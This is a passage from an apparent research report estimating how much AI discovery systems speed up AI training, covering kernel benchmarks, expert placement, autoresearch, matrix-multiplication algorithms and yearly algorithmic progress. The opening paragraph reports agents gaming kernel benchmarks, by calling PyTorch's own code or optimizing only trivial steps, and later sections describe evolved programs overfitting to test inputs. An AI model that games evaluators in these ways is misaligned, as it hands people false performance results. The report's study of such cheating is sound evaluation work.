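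Systems still cheat, but evaluators now expect it. When NVIDIA's researchers ran their own agents on SOL-ExecBench, they flagged and rejected 589 submissions, or 14.5%, for scoring without doing the real work. Kernel-Smith's evaluator checks that the generated kernel runs, because a candidate could otherwise pass as correct by calling PyTorch's own version of the operation. Checking by hand, Du and colleagues also found a milder kind of cheating, in which strong models sometimes rewrite a trivial step, such as an addition, and leave the hard part alone. The resulting kernel is correct and may be slightly faster, but it is of little use to an engineer.

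People can no longer rely much on reading the code to catch faulty kernels, because the median kernel from CompoundingKernel is about 7,000 lines long and the agents write far faster than anyone can review. Qu and colleagues therefore test each new best kernel on matrix shapes outside the benchmark, on extreme values and for memory errors. Their fastest kernel for one problem produced numbers too large for its 16-bit format on extreme inputs. They went back to a safe version, and the speedup factor fell from 1.62 to about 0.48, less than half the speed of the baseline.

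These checks make the 2026 figures much more believable than those of early 2025. NVIDIA's site, which runs its own tests, marks a kernel as correct for all 235 of Amazon's problems. The baseline is now the more serious reason to doubt a number like 4.40.

### Competing with experts

Google's TPUs allow a direct test because experts have written fast kernels for them and published some. *JAXBench* (2026) is a set of 50 TPU workloads, 17 of them from production models. The best search system tested, Autocomp from the University of California, Berkeley, produced code that ran on average 1.36 times as fast as the main baseline, which was code from the XLA compiler.

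For eight of the workloads, the benchmark also includes publicly available kernels that experts optimized by hand. Compared with the compiler's kernels on those eight, Autocomp's were 1.60 times as fast and the experts' were 2.08 times as fast. Autocomp's kernels therefore took about 30% longer to run than the experts', so switching to them would on average slow down a team that already used the experts' library. Autocomp fell behind mainly on specialized kinds of attention.

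AI does sometimes beat the experts, though its reported gains are larger on plain JAX code. Hong (2026), one of Autocomp's developers, reports speedup factors of up to 1.41 on production TPU kernels, including FlashAttention, and up to 4.37 on plain JAX code. *MaxKernel* (2026) describes a Google system that cut the running time of a human-written kernel for one type of attention by 8.68%, a speedup factor of about 1.10. When the system replaced plain JAX code in a newer substitute for attention, the training step became up to 4.70 times as fast.

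Competitions provide another strong baseline, since many skilled people try to win them. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) presents TTT-Discover, a system that keeps training its language model on the problem it is trying to solve. In a competition run by the developer community GPU MODE, its kernels were more than 15% faster than the best human entries on every type of GPU tested. The margin was 50% on NVIDIA's A100, even though the system had timed candidate kernels only on a different chip, the H100, during its search.

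The following table puts these results in order, roughly from the weakest baseline to the strongest.

| Baseline | Discovery system and chip | Speedup factor |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch in eager mode | Kernel-Smith, NVIDIA GPUs | 3.70 on average |
| torch.compile | CompoundingKernel, B200 | 11.2 on average |
| Plain JAX code | MaxKernel, TPU | up to 4.70 |
| NVIDIA's optimized PyTorch code | CompoundingKernel, B200 | 4.40 on average |
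| XLA compiler | Autocomp, TPU v6e | 1.36 on average |
| Production kernel | Qwen3.7-Max with reference code | 1.2 |
| Human-written TPU kernel | MaxKernel, TPU | 1.10 |
| Experts' TPU library, eight kernels | Autocomp, TPU v6e | 0.77 on average |
| Best human competition entry | TTT-Discover, several GPUs | more than 1.15 |

The rows cover different operations and chips, so their order is approximate. Against code that experts had tuned, the results range from a loss of about a quarter to a gain of roughly a half, well short of a factor of 2. AlphaEvolve's 23% gain on the Gemini kernel is fairly good but not unusual in that range.

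### From the kernel to the running system

A kernel can run faster than good production code and still barely speed up the whole system, because it may account for only a small share of the total time. *A2Optimizer* (2026), a paper on tuning the software that runs trained models, criticizes kernel-writing systems for timing kernels only in isolation, which doesn't show their effect on the complete service.

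Du and colleagues contributed Kernel-Smith's code to two open-source programs that run language models, and the maintainers accepted it. In SGLang, they measured the new kernel, which prepares bookkeeping data for attention, at 4.78 times the speed of the code it replaced. Across 24 combinations of batch size and text length, the whole service's response time ranged from 0.35% worse to 1.75% better, with a median improvement of about 0.5%. By Amdahl's law, that median means the old code had been taking less than 1% of the total time.

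In LMDeploy, the kernel handles routing in a mixture-of-experts model, which contains many sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. The kernel was 1.36 times as fast in isolation, a much smaller gain than in SGLang. But routing took roughly 7% to 11% of the time, so the complete system processed between 1.85% and 3% more text per second, about four or five times the overall gain in SGLang.

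Du and colleagues' largest speedup, a factor of 14.59, came from a kernel for a module that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had recently released with a research paper. Hardly anyone had had time to optimize the module, and Du and colleagues give no figure for the kernel's effect on a complete model.

The SGLang and LMDeploy results are for inference, not training, but the same arithmetic applies. In these two cases, one successful kernel improved the complete system by roughly 0.5% to 3%, and the 1% for Gemini falls within that range.

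### Placing experts on chips

Discovery systems can also improve the code that decides where work runs. In a mixture-of-experts model, some experts get more traffic than others, and the GPUs that hold the busiest ones become overloaded. A balancing program copies those experts, spreads the copies over the GPUs, and must rebalance when the traffic changes.

Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Barbarians at the Gate*, had OpenEvolve search for a faster balancing program. They started from DeepSeek's open-source version, which loops through the experts in Python and puts each one on the GPU with the least work. That version took about 540 milliseconds to rebalance. They also had access to unpublished code from an unnamed leading AI laboratory. It replaced the loop with fast operations on whole arrays of numbers and assigned experts to GPUs in a zigzag order, so that each GPU got a mix of busy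 and less busy ones. The laboratory's code took 19.6 milliseconds and balanced the load equally well.

OpenEvolve found the zigzag independently, refined it, and cut the time to 3.7 milliseconds with the same balance. The search took about five hours and cost less than $10.

That is a speedup factor of 146 over the open-source program and 5.3 over the laboratory's own code. Cheng and colleagues round the second figure to 5.0 in the text, but their summary table gives a factor of 2 for the same comparison, and they don't explain the difference. Whichever is right, the laboratory's engineers had already achieved a factor of 28 over the open-source program. A researcher without access to their code would naturally have published the factor of 146, which includes that earlier gain.

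It is also unclear how much the faster program would speed up a running model. It saves about 16 milliseconds each time the system rebalances. The saving would be negligible if the system rebalanced every ten minutes, and at most 1.6% if it rebalanced every second. Cheng and colleagues tested the program in a 168-line simulator, not in a working service.

The researchers regard their results as a lower bound because different students ran the 11 case studies in parallel over one summer, without carefully tuning the search, and because better language models should do better. They also report disappointing results, which makes the successes more credible. On one task the search only matched the best published method, and on another, compressing a model's parameters, it did clearly worse.

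Later tests are a reason for more caution. In *AIChilles*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) took 30 programs that AI had evolved for five such problems, including expert placement. They searched for valid inputs on which each program did worse than the human-written original, and found 49 distinct weaknesses. In most cases the evolved program became much slower than the original, and in others it used far more memory, gave a worse solution or crashed.

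One evolved program for placing experts shows how this can happen. The original assigns one copy at a time to whichever expert is busiest at that moment. The evolved version saves time by listing the busiest experts and assigning 20 copies from the list at once. With 8 experts and 288 places to fill, the list has only 8 entries, and the program crashes when it tries to read a ninth. The evaluator's tests did not include that combination.

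Zhou and colleagues then added their weakness search to the evaluator, so that a candidate lost points if it failed on any input. For a program that places whole models on GPUs, the improvement over the human version fell from 19% to zero. For one that orders database transactions, it fell from 49% to 3.9%. For expert placement, however, the sturdier program scored higher than the fragile one had. So some gains are real, but a large part of some published improvements comes from poorly chosen test inputs.

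Programming contests show the same weakness. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) took solutions that four discovery systems had improved on public test cases and rescored them on private ones. Two of the four systems had overfitted on at least 30% of the problems, meaning their gains were specific to the public cases. On one problem, OpenEvolve's private rating rose by 1,606 points, while another system's fell by 1,610 even though its public score had gone up.

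This risk is lower for training kernels than for schedulers, because a long run repeats the same few shapes. An engineer can test the new kernel on those shapes and use the old one for all others.

### Autoresearch on a small language model

In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let a coding agent change the training method itself, which faster kernels leave unchanged. His program, autoresearch, works on nanochat, a compact set of code for training small language models. The agent edits the training code, trains a model for up to five minutes, and measures how well the model predicts text it wasn't trained on. If the result is better, the agent keeps the edit and builds on it; otherwise it goes back to the previous version.

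Because the time limit is fixed, this evaluator measures an unusually broad range of improvements. An edit can succeed by making each training step faster or by helping the model learn more from each step, and the result reflects only their combined effect.

Over two days the agent ran about 700 experiments on a model with 12 layers and found 20 changes that helped, according to Fortune (2026). Karpathy then applied all 20 changes to a model with 24 layers and measured how long that model took to train to the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. adlrocha's *Auto-research* reports that the time fell 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80, which is a speedup factor of 1.12 for the complete training run.

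The agent started from a decent baseline that Karpathy had tuned by hand. Training GPT-2 in 2019 took 168 hours and cost about $43,000, and nanochat had already cut the cost to about $48 on eight H100 GPUs. Karpathy was surprised that the agent could still find so much to improve.

*The Dawn of Autonomous ML* lists mostly corrections to the training recipe. Karpathy's attention code lacked a multiplier, so the model spread its attention too thinly over the text. One group of parameters had no regularization, which keeps parameters from growing too large. The agent also found that the limit on how much earlier text some layers could use was too strict. It adjusted the starting values of the parameters and several optimizer settings. An expert would consider all of these changes normal things to try. The agent's advantage was that it could try hundreds of them, which a person would find tedious.

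These changes carry over from 12 layers to 24, the most important finding of the experiment. But both models are tiny by current standards, and many training tricks that help small models help large ones less or even harm them. Optimizer settings and starting values often need to change with model size. Leading laboratories also employ people to find this kind of mistake, so there may be fewer left in their code. The 11% saving is evidence that the method works on a good hobbyist's project, but it is a fairly weak guide to how much the method would save on a frontier run.

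Another concern is that all of the experiments measured success on the same text, so some useless edits will look helpful by luck. If that happened to only one useless edit in 50, 700 experiments would produce about 14 false improvements. Karpathy warned that "these things are fragile", adlrocha writes, and some gains from one session didn't reappear in the next. The test on the larger model gives some protection, since 20 lucky accidents wouldn't cut its training time by 11%, but it can't show which of the 20 changes contributed to the cut.

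SkyPilot, which sells software for running jobs in the cloud, repeated the experiment on a larger scale. With 16 GPUs, the agent ran about 910 experiments in eight hours and reduced the model's prediction error by 2.87%. This number measures quality after a fixed training time, so it isn't comparable with the 11%. Converting it into time saved would require knowing how much longer the old code would need to train to reach the same error.

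People have found much larger savings on small models. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of performance on eight H100 GPUs, the record fell from 45 minutes in June 2024 to just under 3 minutes. This speedup of more than 15 times came from a long series of changes by a community. An 11% gain from two days of automated work would be one good step in such a series.

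The search also has to save more compute than it uses. Two days of experiments saved about 13 minutes on each run of the larger model, so nobody would do this for a single run at that size. The search would be far more worthwhile if a recipe from small experiments saved even 1% of a training run that occupies tens of thousands of chips for months.

### Klarna and Schrödinger

The largest gains for complete training runs come from two of Google's customers. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, used AlphaEvolve to double the training throughput of one of its models. The search went through nearly 6,000 candidate programs in three weeks. Schrödinger, which makes simulation software for drug and materials research, reported roughly a fourfold speedup for its machine-learned force fields. These are neural networks that predict the forces between atoms, replacing much slower calculations from quantum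 physics.

Both numbers come from the companies involved, and Google published them to promote a product. That is no reason to think they are false, since customers can easily time a training run before and after a change, and a factor of 2 or 4 is much too large to be measurement noise. But Google naturally chose to publicize customers with striking results, so we can't infer a typical customer's gain from these two.

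The efficiency of the customers' old code is the bigger unknown. If Klarna doubled its throughput purely by raising utilization, its training had been running at less than 50% of the chips' peak rate, which is common even in well-run projects. A fourfold speedup at Schrödinger would mean its training had been running at less than 25%. Such a low figure is plausible for force fields, because they involve many small, irregular operations that AI chips handle badly, and far fewer engineers have worked on them than on language models.

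The search could also have reduced the amount of arithmetic or switched to less precise numbers, which chips process faster. In that case the old utilization could have been higher, and the customers would need to check that their models were still as accurate.

Tobias Lütke, the chief executive of Shopify, ran a tool derived from autoresearch on Liquid, the software that generates the pages of the company's online shops. According to SkyPilot, about 120 experiments cut the time to read and fill in a page template by 53%, a speedup factor of 2.1, and all 974 existing tests still passed. Liquid is unrelated to AI training, but the example makes Klarna's result easier to believe because it shows that code in heavy use for years can still be made much faster.

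Klarna's result is also a poor forecast for Gemini, because a payments company has little reason to keep a team of kernel specialists, while Google has had one working on its training code for years. Customers like Klarna can now get some of the benefit of such a team in three weeks. As a share of training spending, that may be worth more to them than the 1% gain was to Google.

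## What new mathematical algorithms have added

Discovery systems and other AI models have found new mathematical algorithms that get the same answer with fewer arithmetic operations, but no laboratory appears to have reported a training saving from any of them. Most of the gains so far came from doing the same arithmetic faster, including Google's 1% saving in training Gemini, which came from a tiling rule. A few came from better training recipes.

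### 48 multiplications instead of 49

Multiplying two complex numbers shows how an algorithm can save multiplications. The product of *a* + *b*i and *c* + *d*i is (*ac* − *bd*) + (*ad* + *bc*)i, which takes four multiplications to calculate directly. Because *ad* + *bc* equals (*a* + *b*)(*c* + *d*) − *ac* − *bd*, three multiplications are enough, with a few more additions: *ac*, *bd* and (*a* + *b*)(*c* + *d*).

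In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a similar trick for matrices. The ordinary way to multiply two 2×2 matrices takes eight multiplications, and his method takes seven. The method doesn't depend on *xy* being equal to *yx*, so it still works when the entries are themselves matrices, for which the order of multiplication matters. A 4×4 matrix is a 2×2 arrangement of 2×2 blocks, so using the trick at both levels takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of 64.

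For 56 years, the best known method for multiplying two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers took 49 multiplications. AlphaEvolve evolved a search program that found a method with 48. Novikov and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to reduce the best known count for 14 matrix-multiplication problems in all. For a 3×4 matrix times a 4×7 matrix, for example, the count fell from 66 to 63.

The saving grows with the size of the matrix, because each block can be split again. Each level of splitting requires 48 block multiplications instead of the 49 in Strassen's method, which saves about 2%. A matrix of side 4⁷ = 16,384 takes seven levels to reduce to single numbers, so the total number of multiplications is (48/49)⁷ = 0.866 of Strassen's, or about 13% lower.

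The largest language models use matrices of that size, but splitting them seven times would be impractical on an AI chip. After three splits the blocks are 256 wide, and multiplying two of them gives only 128 operations per byte, about half of what a TPU v5e needs. After two splits the blocks are 1,024 wide, which is large enough, and the ideal saving over Strassen's method is 4%.

Even this 4% refers only to the number of multiplications, not to running time. The method replaces multiplications with extra additions of whole blocks, which move more data through the chip's main memory. AI chips also have circuits built for the standard method, so multiplications are the fastest part of the work.

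The new algorithm looks even less useful for training when its improvement over Strassen's is measured against the ordinary method of multiplying matrices. Standard libraries for AI chips use the ordinary method, which takes 64 block multiplications per level, not 49. On paper, one level of splitting would save a laboratory 23.4% of its multiplications with Strassen's algorithm and 25% with AlphaEvolve's. Laboratories could always have used Strassen's algorithm and mostly haven't, so another 1.6 percentage points are unlikely to lead them to switch.

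The original version also has complex coefficients, whereas language models use real numbers. AlphaEvolve's 48 multiplications are therefore between complex numbers even if both matrices are real. At three real multiplications each, that could be as many as 144, more than twice the ordinary 64. Within weeks, Dumas and Pernet (2025), in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, used a symmetry of the problem to turn the procedure into an equivalent one with only rational coefficients. Their version works in every number system except those in which 1 + 1 = 0.

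Rounding errors are another obstacle, because training uses numbers of 16 bits or fewer, and adding and subtracting blocks of matrices can magnify the errors. *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices* (2026) presents a more accurate version that still needs only 48 multiplications. To affect training, it would have to be built into a kernel that runs faster than the ordinary one at low precision without making the model learn worse.

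### AlphaTensor's timings

AlphaTensor, a more specialized system that DeepMind presented in 2022, came closer to a practical gain. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (Chen and Jiang, 2026), it represents a matrix multiplication problem as a three-dimensional grid of numbers, which is 4×4×4 for a pair of 2×2 matrices. Each move uses one multiplication, and the system searches for a way to finish in as few moves as possible, much as AlphaZero, the system it was built from, searched for winning moves in chess. For 4×4 matrices, it found a method that needs 47 multiplications, but the method works only in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, so it can't be used for AI training.

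DeepMind also ran a version that rewarded algorithms for running quickly on a particular chip. The company reported that the resulting algorithms multiplied large matrices 10–20% faster than commonly used algorithms on the same hardware, either NVIDIA's V100 or Google's TPU v2. This is a measured gain in speed rather than a lower count of multiplications, and it shows that using fewer multiplications can save time if the search takes the hardware into account.

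If matrix multiplication took 60% of a training run and a gain like that made all of it 1.15 times as fast, the run would be 0.6 × (1 − 1/1.15), or about 8%, shorter, which is a large gain. Google has had these algorithms since 2022, yet the matrix-multiplication gain it announced for Gemini in 2025 was 1% and came from tiling. The most likely explanation is that the earlier speedups didn't carry over to newer chips, lower precision or the matrix shapes used in training, though Google hasn't said so. Anyone using AlphaTensor's approach today would have to repeat the search on current chips, with a current production kernel as the baseline.

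### The exponent of matrix multiplication

Mathematicians usually study how fast the number of operations grows as matrices get larger. The ordinary method takes about *n*³ operations to multiply two *n* × *n* matrices. The matrix-multiplication exponent, written ω, is the smallest power of *n* that any method can approach. It can't be below 2, because the product has *n*² entries.

In August 2026 AlphaEvolve helped lower the best known upper limit on ω from 2.371339 to 2.371177. Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve*, started from an existing proof technique that turns the search for an upper limit into an optimization problem. Any valid solution proves an upper limit on ω, and better solutions prove smaller upper limits. They reformulated the problem so that AI chips could work on a larger version,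 with about 7 million adjustable numbers instead of 25,000. Their own optimization program produced about 60% of the improvement, and AlphaEvolve's changes to the program produced the other 40%.

The record lasted about two months (Fortnow and Gasarch, *When is it plausible that a result is optimal?*, 2026). In early October OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that ω is at most 9/4, or 2.25. This was a far bigger step, since all the work from 1990 to August 2026 had changed only the third decimal place of the bound (*Semidirect sums of tensors and the matrix multiplication exponent*, 2026). On November 24 OpenAI proved that no method can do better, so ω is exactly 9/4.

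The following table converts the exponents into operation counts for a 16,384 × 16,384 matrix. The counts omit constant factors, which determine whether a method is usable in practice.

| Method | Exponent | Reduction in operations against the ordinary method, constants ignored |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary method | 3 | none |
| Strassen, 1969 | 2.807 | 6.5 times fewer |
| 48 multiplications, 2025 | 2.792 | 7.5 times fewer |
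| Coppersmith and Winograd, 1990 | 2.3755 | 428 times fewer |
| Alman and colleagues, 2024 | 2.371339 | 446.1 times fewer |
| AlphaEvolve's record, August 2026 | 2.371177 | 446.8 times fewer |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | 2.25 | 1,448 times fewer |

AlphaEvolve's record would therefore save about 0.16% of the operations at this size, even if constant factors didn't matter. OpenAI's result would save a great deal, but its first proof showed that fast methods exist without constructing one, so there was no algorithm to run.

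*Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) gave an explicit algorithm at the end of October. It builds on a trick, taken from OpenAI's proof, for getting several polynomial products from fewer multiplications. To multiply a polynomial *A* by each of *c* + 1 others, *P*₁, *P*₂ and so on, you multiply *A* by the *c* differences *P*₁ − *zP*₂, *P*₂ − *zP*₃ and so on, where *z* is the polynomials' variable. If you then multiply the results by 1, *z*, *z*² and so on and add them up, everything cancels except *AP*₁ at the low end and the last product at the high end. When *c* is large enough, the two don't overlap, so you can read off *AP*₁ and work out the other products one after another.

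That alone gains nothing, because the differences are slightly longer than the original polynomials. But the gap between the two ends has room for part of yet another product, so *c* multiplications yield *c* + 2 results. Pass repeats the trick in many variables, which multiplies the gain, and converts the result into a rule for matrices like Strassen's. For a given *c*, the method can reach any exponent above

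(3/2) × log(1 + 3/(*c* − 1)) ÷ log(1 + 2/*c*)

With *c* = 10 this is about 2.367, already better than AlphaEvolve's record. With *c* = 100 it is 2.261, and it approaches 2.25 as *c* grows.

Strassen's rule works on a 2×2 arrangement of blocks, while Pass's rule needs a vastly larger arrangement before it saves anything. Pass calls the algorithm "galactic" because its constants are enormous. Every matrix in a training run is far too small for it. A rule with a similar exponent could affect training only if it worked on a small number of blocks, and it would then face the same memory and rounding problems as the 48-multiplication algorithm.

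OpenAI's lower limit doesn't rule that out. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) reports that the limit also applies to matrices of any fixed size, so multiplying two of side *n* takes at least *n*^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions. For side 16,384 that is about 1.5 billion, whereas the ordinary method uses 4.4 trillion, almost 2,900 times as many. Much better algorithms could exist for matrices of practical size, but the proof doesn't show how to find them. Maier doesn't expect the result to change practical computing.

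### Faster Fourier transforms

A Fourier transform breaks a signal, such as a sound recording, into its frequencies. Since 1965 programmers have used the fast Fourier transform, which takes about *n* log *n* operations for *n* samples. In October 2026 OpenAI published a method that slightly lowers the exponent on the logarithm. Cook (2026) writes in *Faster Fourier Transform* that this beats the old algorithm "in some VERY theoretical sense".

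OpenAI's result of November 24 is much stronger. OpenAI proved that the minimum number of operations for a Fourier transform of *n* numbers is *n* times the square root of log *n*, to within a factor of an arbitrarily small power of log *n*. The proof counts only weighted sums of two numbers that the computer already has.

The new method replaces a factor of log *n* with its square root, so it could be at most √(log *n*) times as fast. Maier (2026) calculates in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* that this limit is 4 to 5 times for a million samples, where log *n* is about 20. For 8,192 samples it is about 3.6 times. Real programs would gain less or nothing, because the operation count leaves out memory access and data movement, which take up most of the time. Maier adds that OpenAI's paper contains no implementation and no explicit constants.

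Standard language models use no Fourier transforms, so making these faster would not speed up their training. Some experimental substitutes for attention do use them, to apply long filters to a text. If such a model spent 5% of its training time on Fourier transforms, making them 4.5 times as fast would shorten the run by about 3.9%. The result would speed up AI training in practice only if someone turned it into a program that beats the existing one on an AI chip, and if a kind of model that relies on Fourier transforms became widely used.

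## How fast software and hardware improve each year

Training gets cheaper every year for many reasons unrelated to AlphaEvolve, so whether a 1% saving is large depends on how fast those other improvements are. Hardware progress is easier to measure than software progress. A dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing capacity as it did a year earlier. Software progress, the yearly fall in the training compute needed to reach a fixed capability, is probably faster, but central estimates range from about 1.6× to 60× a year. For the leading companies' own models, most of the evidence fits a rate between 2× and 10×.

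### From release dates to a yearly rate

A rate of 3× a year means that a new model needs a third of the training compute that an equally capable model needed a year earlier. Suppose that a model released in January 2023 took 10²⁴ operations to train, and that one released in January 2025 matches it with 10²³. The requirement fell by a factor of 10 in two years, which is √10, or about 3.2× a year. In general,

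yearly rate = (old training compute ÷ new training compute)^(1 ÷ years between releases)

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) compares two of Alibaba's Qwen models. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, did better on benchmarks, and took roughly a tenth of the compute to train. A tenfold reduction in 7.5 months is equivalent to about 40× a year.

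Some pairs of models give absurd estimates of yearly software progress. *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), a newsletter by Anson Ho of the research institute Epoch AI, gives the example of GPT-5 and Grok 4. GPT-5 came out about a month later, performed about as well, and used around a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, in a year. The two companies presumably had different methods all along, and the formula counts the difference between them as progress over time.

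Comparing models released further apart reduces the effect of such accidents. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, took about as much compute to train as GPT-3, from 2020, but scores far higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Ho uses the way scores rise with compute among GPT models to estimate how much more compute GPT-3's methods would have needed to reach the higher score. This implies that training efficiency improved 2–5× a year.

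People outside the companies can't do much better than this by comparing a single pair of models, because companies often keep their training compute secret and models soon reach the maximum score on any one benchmark. Researchers therefore pool data from many models, which requires assumptions about how capability, compute and time are related.

### Estimates from released models

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) gives the best-known estimate of algorithmic progress, about 3× a year, based on hundreds of language models released between 2012 and 2023. The estimate covers pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text, but not post-training, which teaches the model to follow instructions and reason through problems. Epoch AI now gives the estimate a 95% interval of 1.5× to 64×, which is wider than the original interval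 because of newer data.

The statistical model behind the 3× estimate assumes that all laboratories have equally good software at any given time. Parker Whitfill has objected that this can bias the result in either direction. If the laboratories with the most compute also have the best methods, some of the gains from their software are attributed to compute, and the model underestimates software progress. It overestimates progress if laboratories with good methods tend to buy less compute. Ho calls the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" and accepts that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower than the one in the 2024 paper.

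Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to get around the problem of short-lived benchmarks. They combined the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale of capability, on which GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. They then assumed that

capability = *k* × ln(training compute) + *b*

where *k* is how much extra compute helps and *b* is the quality of the software. To estimate *k*, they used three generations of Meta's Llama models, because models of different sizes within a generation share nearly the same recipe. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. Getting the same rise from compute alone would mean multiplying it by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, so the estimate is 6× a year.

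The range is 1× to 50×, mainly because *k* differs between Llama generations. The first two imply 5× and 4× a year. In the third, Llama 3.1, larger models gained less from their extra compute, which implies that more of the industry's progress came from software and raises the estimate to 20×. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to exclude it. These estimates depend on very little data, with only four models per generation.

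Scher instead estimates how quickly the compute needed to match an existing capability falls. For each of a series of scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, Scher identified the models that reached the score with less compute than any earlier model and fitted a line to the falling minimum. The median decline is 16× a year. A mean weighted toward the better-documented scores is 57× a year, which is rounded to 60× in the title.

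The individual lines fall by between 2× and about 30,000× a year. The steepest is for a score of 45, which xAI's Grok 3 reached first with an enormous amount of compute. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with roughly a tenth as much. The line stays very steep without Grok 3, but removing the whole line for 45 lowers the weighted mean from 57× to about 25×. After considering other evidence, Scher estimates 20×, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×.

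Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, a co-author of the Rosetta Stone paper, objected that such scattered results show the method is unreliable. But Shah agreed that 3× is too low for catching up, and he forecast a 13-fold fall over the following year, close to Scher's forecast of a 20-fold fall.

Catching up should be faster than advancing the frontier, because the later developer can train on a stronger model's output, a method called distillation. According to Epoch AI, an early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the original BERT model's abilities with 3% of its training compute, not counting the compute used to train BERT itself. A company training the most capable model yet has no better model to copy, so the rate at the frontier is a fairer measure for Gemini than Scher's 60×.

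Ho's best guess is 10× a year for all training, including post-training, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×, though he says this guess could easily change. One reason for a figure above 3× is that the first reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, needed roughly a tenth of the compute to get the same scores on some science and mathematics benchmarks. But developers aim their training at benchmarks, so the rate for tests is probably higher than the rate for useful work.

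Several other sources give lower figures than Ho's. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses 2–6× a year, from a 2024 study. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) lists three sources that give 3–4× a year, one of them a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

### Changes that help more at larger scale

At 10× a year, training would have become a million times as efficient in the six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. Ho finds this hard to believe because the two models' designs are so similar. Researchers can test the 10× rate with controlled experiments instead of comparing the models companies released. They train old and new designs themselves and measure the compute each one needs.

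In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) began with ablations on small language models, replacing one modern component at a time with its older equivalent to measure how much compute the modern one saves. They tested optimizers, ways of encoding word order, and several other components, most of which saved less than a factor of 2. Multiplying the separate savings gave a total of 21.7× over a design from before 2017, but the measured total was 7.9×. Improvements to a training recipe overlap, as Fan and colleagues' three ways of fetching parameters did.

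The 2024 paper implied a total gain of about 22,000× between 2012 and 2023, which small improvements like these couldn't explain. Gundlach and colleagues therefore tested whether some changes save more when more compute is available. They trained Transformers and LSTMs at a range of sizes. The Transformer, introduced in 2017, is the design that nearly all language models now use. The LSTM is an older design that reads text one token at a time.

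For both Transformers and LSTMs, the part of the loss that training can remove shrinks as a power of compute. The exponent is 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so cutting this part of the loss by 10% takes about 3.1 times as much compute with a Transformer and 4.8 times as much with an LSTM. The Transformer's compute advantage therefore grows as the loss falls. In the experiments, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer at a high loss and 29 times as much at a lower one.

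The other change whose benefit grew with scale was a correction to how developers divide compute between model size and training text. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended spending most of any increase in compute on size, so a developer with ten times the compute would train a model about 5.4 times as large on 1.9 times as much text. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that size and text should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each for the same increase in compute. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the benefit of this change from published formulas, assuming that developers had followed the older advice.

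They then extrapolated everything to 1.3 × 10²² operations, their figure for a large training run in 2023:

| Change | Saving in training compute |
|---|---|
| From the LSTM to the Transformer | 352× |
| Rebalancing model size and text | 3.7× |
| Other changes they counted | 2.6× |
| Total | about 3,360× |

The total works out to about 2.1× a year over 11 years. The two changes that depend on scale account for 88% of it, measured in logarithms so that multiplied factors can be added. An earlier version of the paper, which Epoch AI discusses, extrapolated further, to 10²³ operations, and found a total of over 20,000×, or 2.23× a year. The totals differ much more than the yearly rates because small yearly differences compound over a decade.

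The weak point is that the experiments used between 10¹³ and 10¹⁸ operations, so predictions for 10²³ extend the fitted curves by five orders of magnitude. Ho calls this extrapolation heroic. The final experiments ran for three days on eight GPUs, and few people have studied how to scale up LSTMs, so better tuning could narrow the gap between the designs. Gundlach and colleagues recalculated the total with the difference between the exponents 25% smaller or larger, keeping the curves fixed at a point inside the measured range, and got 485× to 35,860×. As a yearly rate, that is only 1.75× to 2.6×, so the experiments constrain the rate more tightly than the total. A different way of varying the curves gives a far wider range.

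The paper may also understate the saving from mixture-of-experts designs, which it puts at a fixed 2×. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two studies that estimate 7× and 20× at large scale, with the saving still growing.

If the main finding is right, much of the progress that seems to come from a steady stream of inventions comes from the growing benefits of a few old ones. Using the earlier version's numbers, Forethought calculates that a developer who kept up with the largest training runs gained about 21,400×, while one who stayed at 10¹⁸ operations throughout gained 155×. The rate also depends on the baseline. In Gundlach and colleagues' calculation, a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models improves by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but doesn't improve at all after the initial factor of 2 when measured against ordinary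 Transformers.

### Better data

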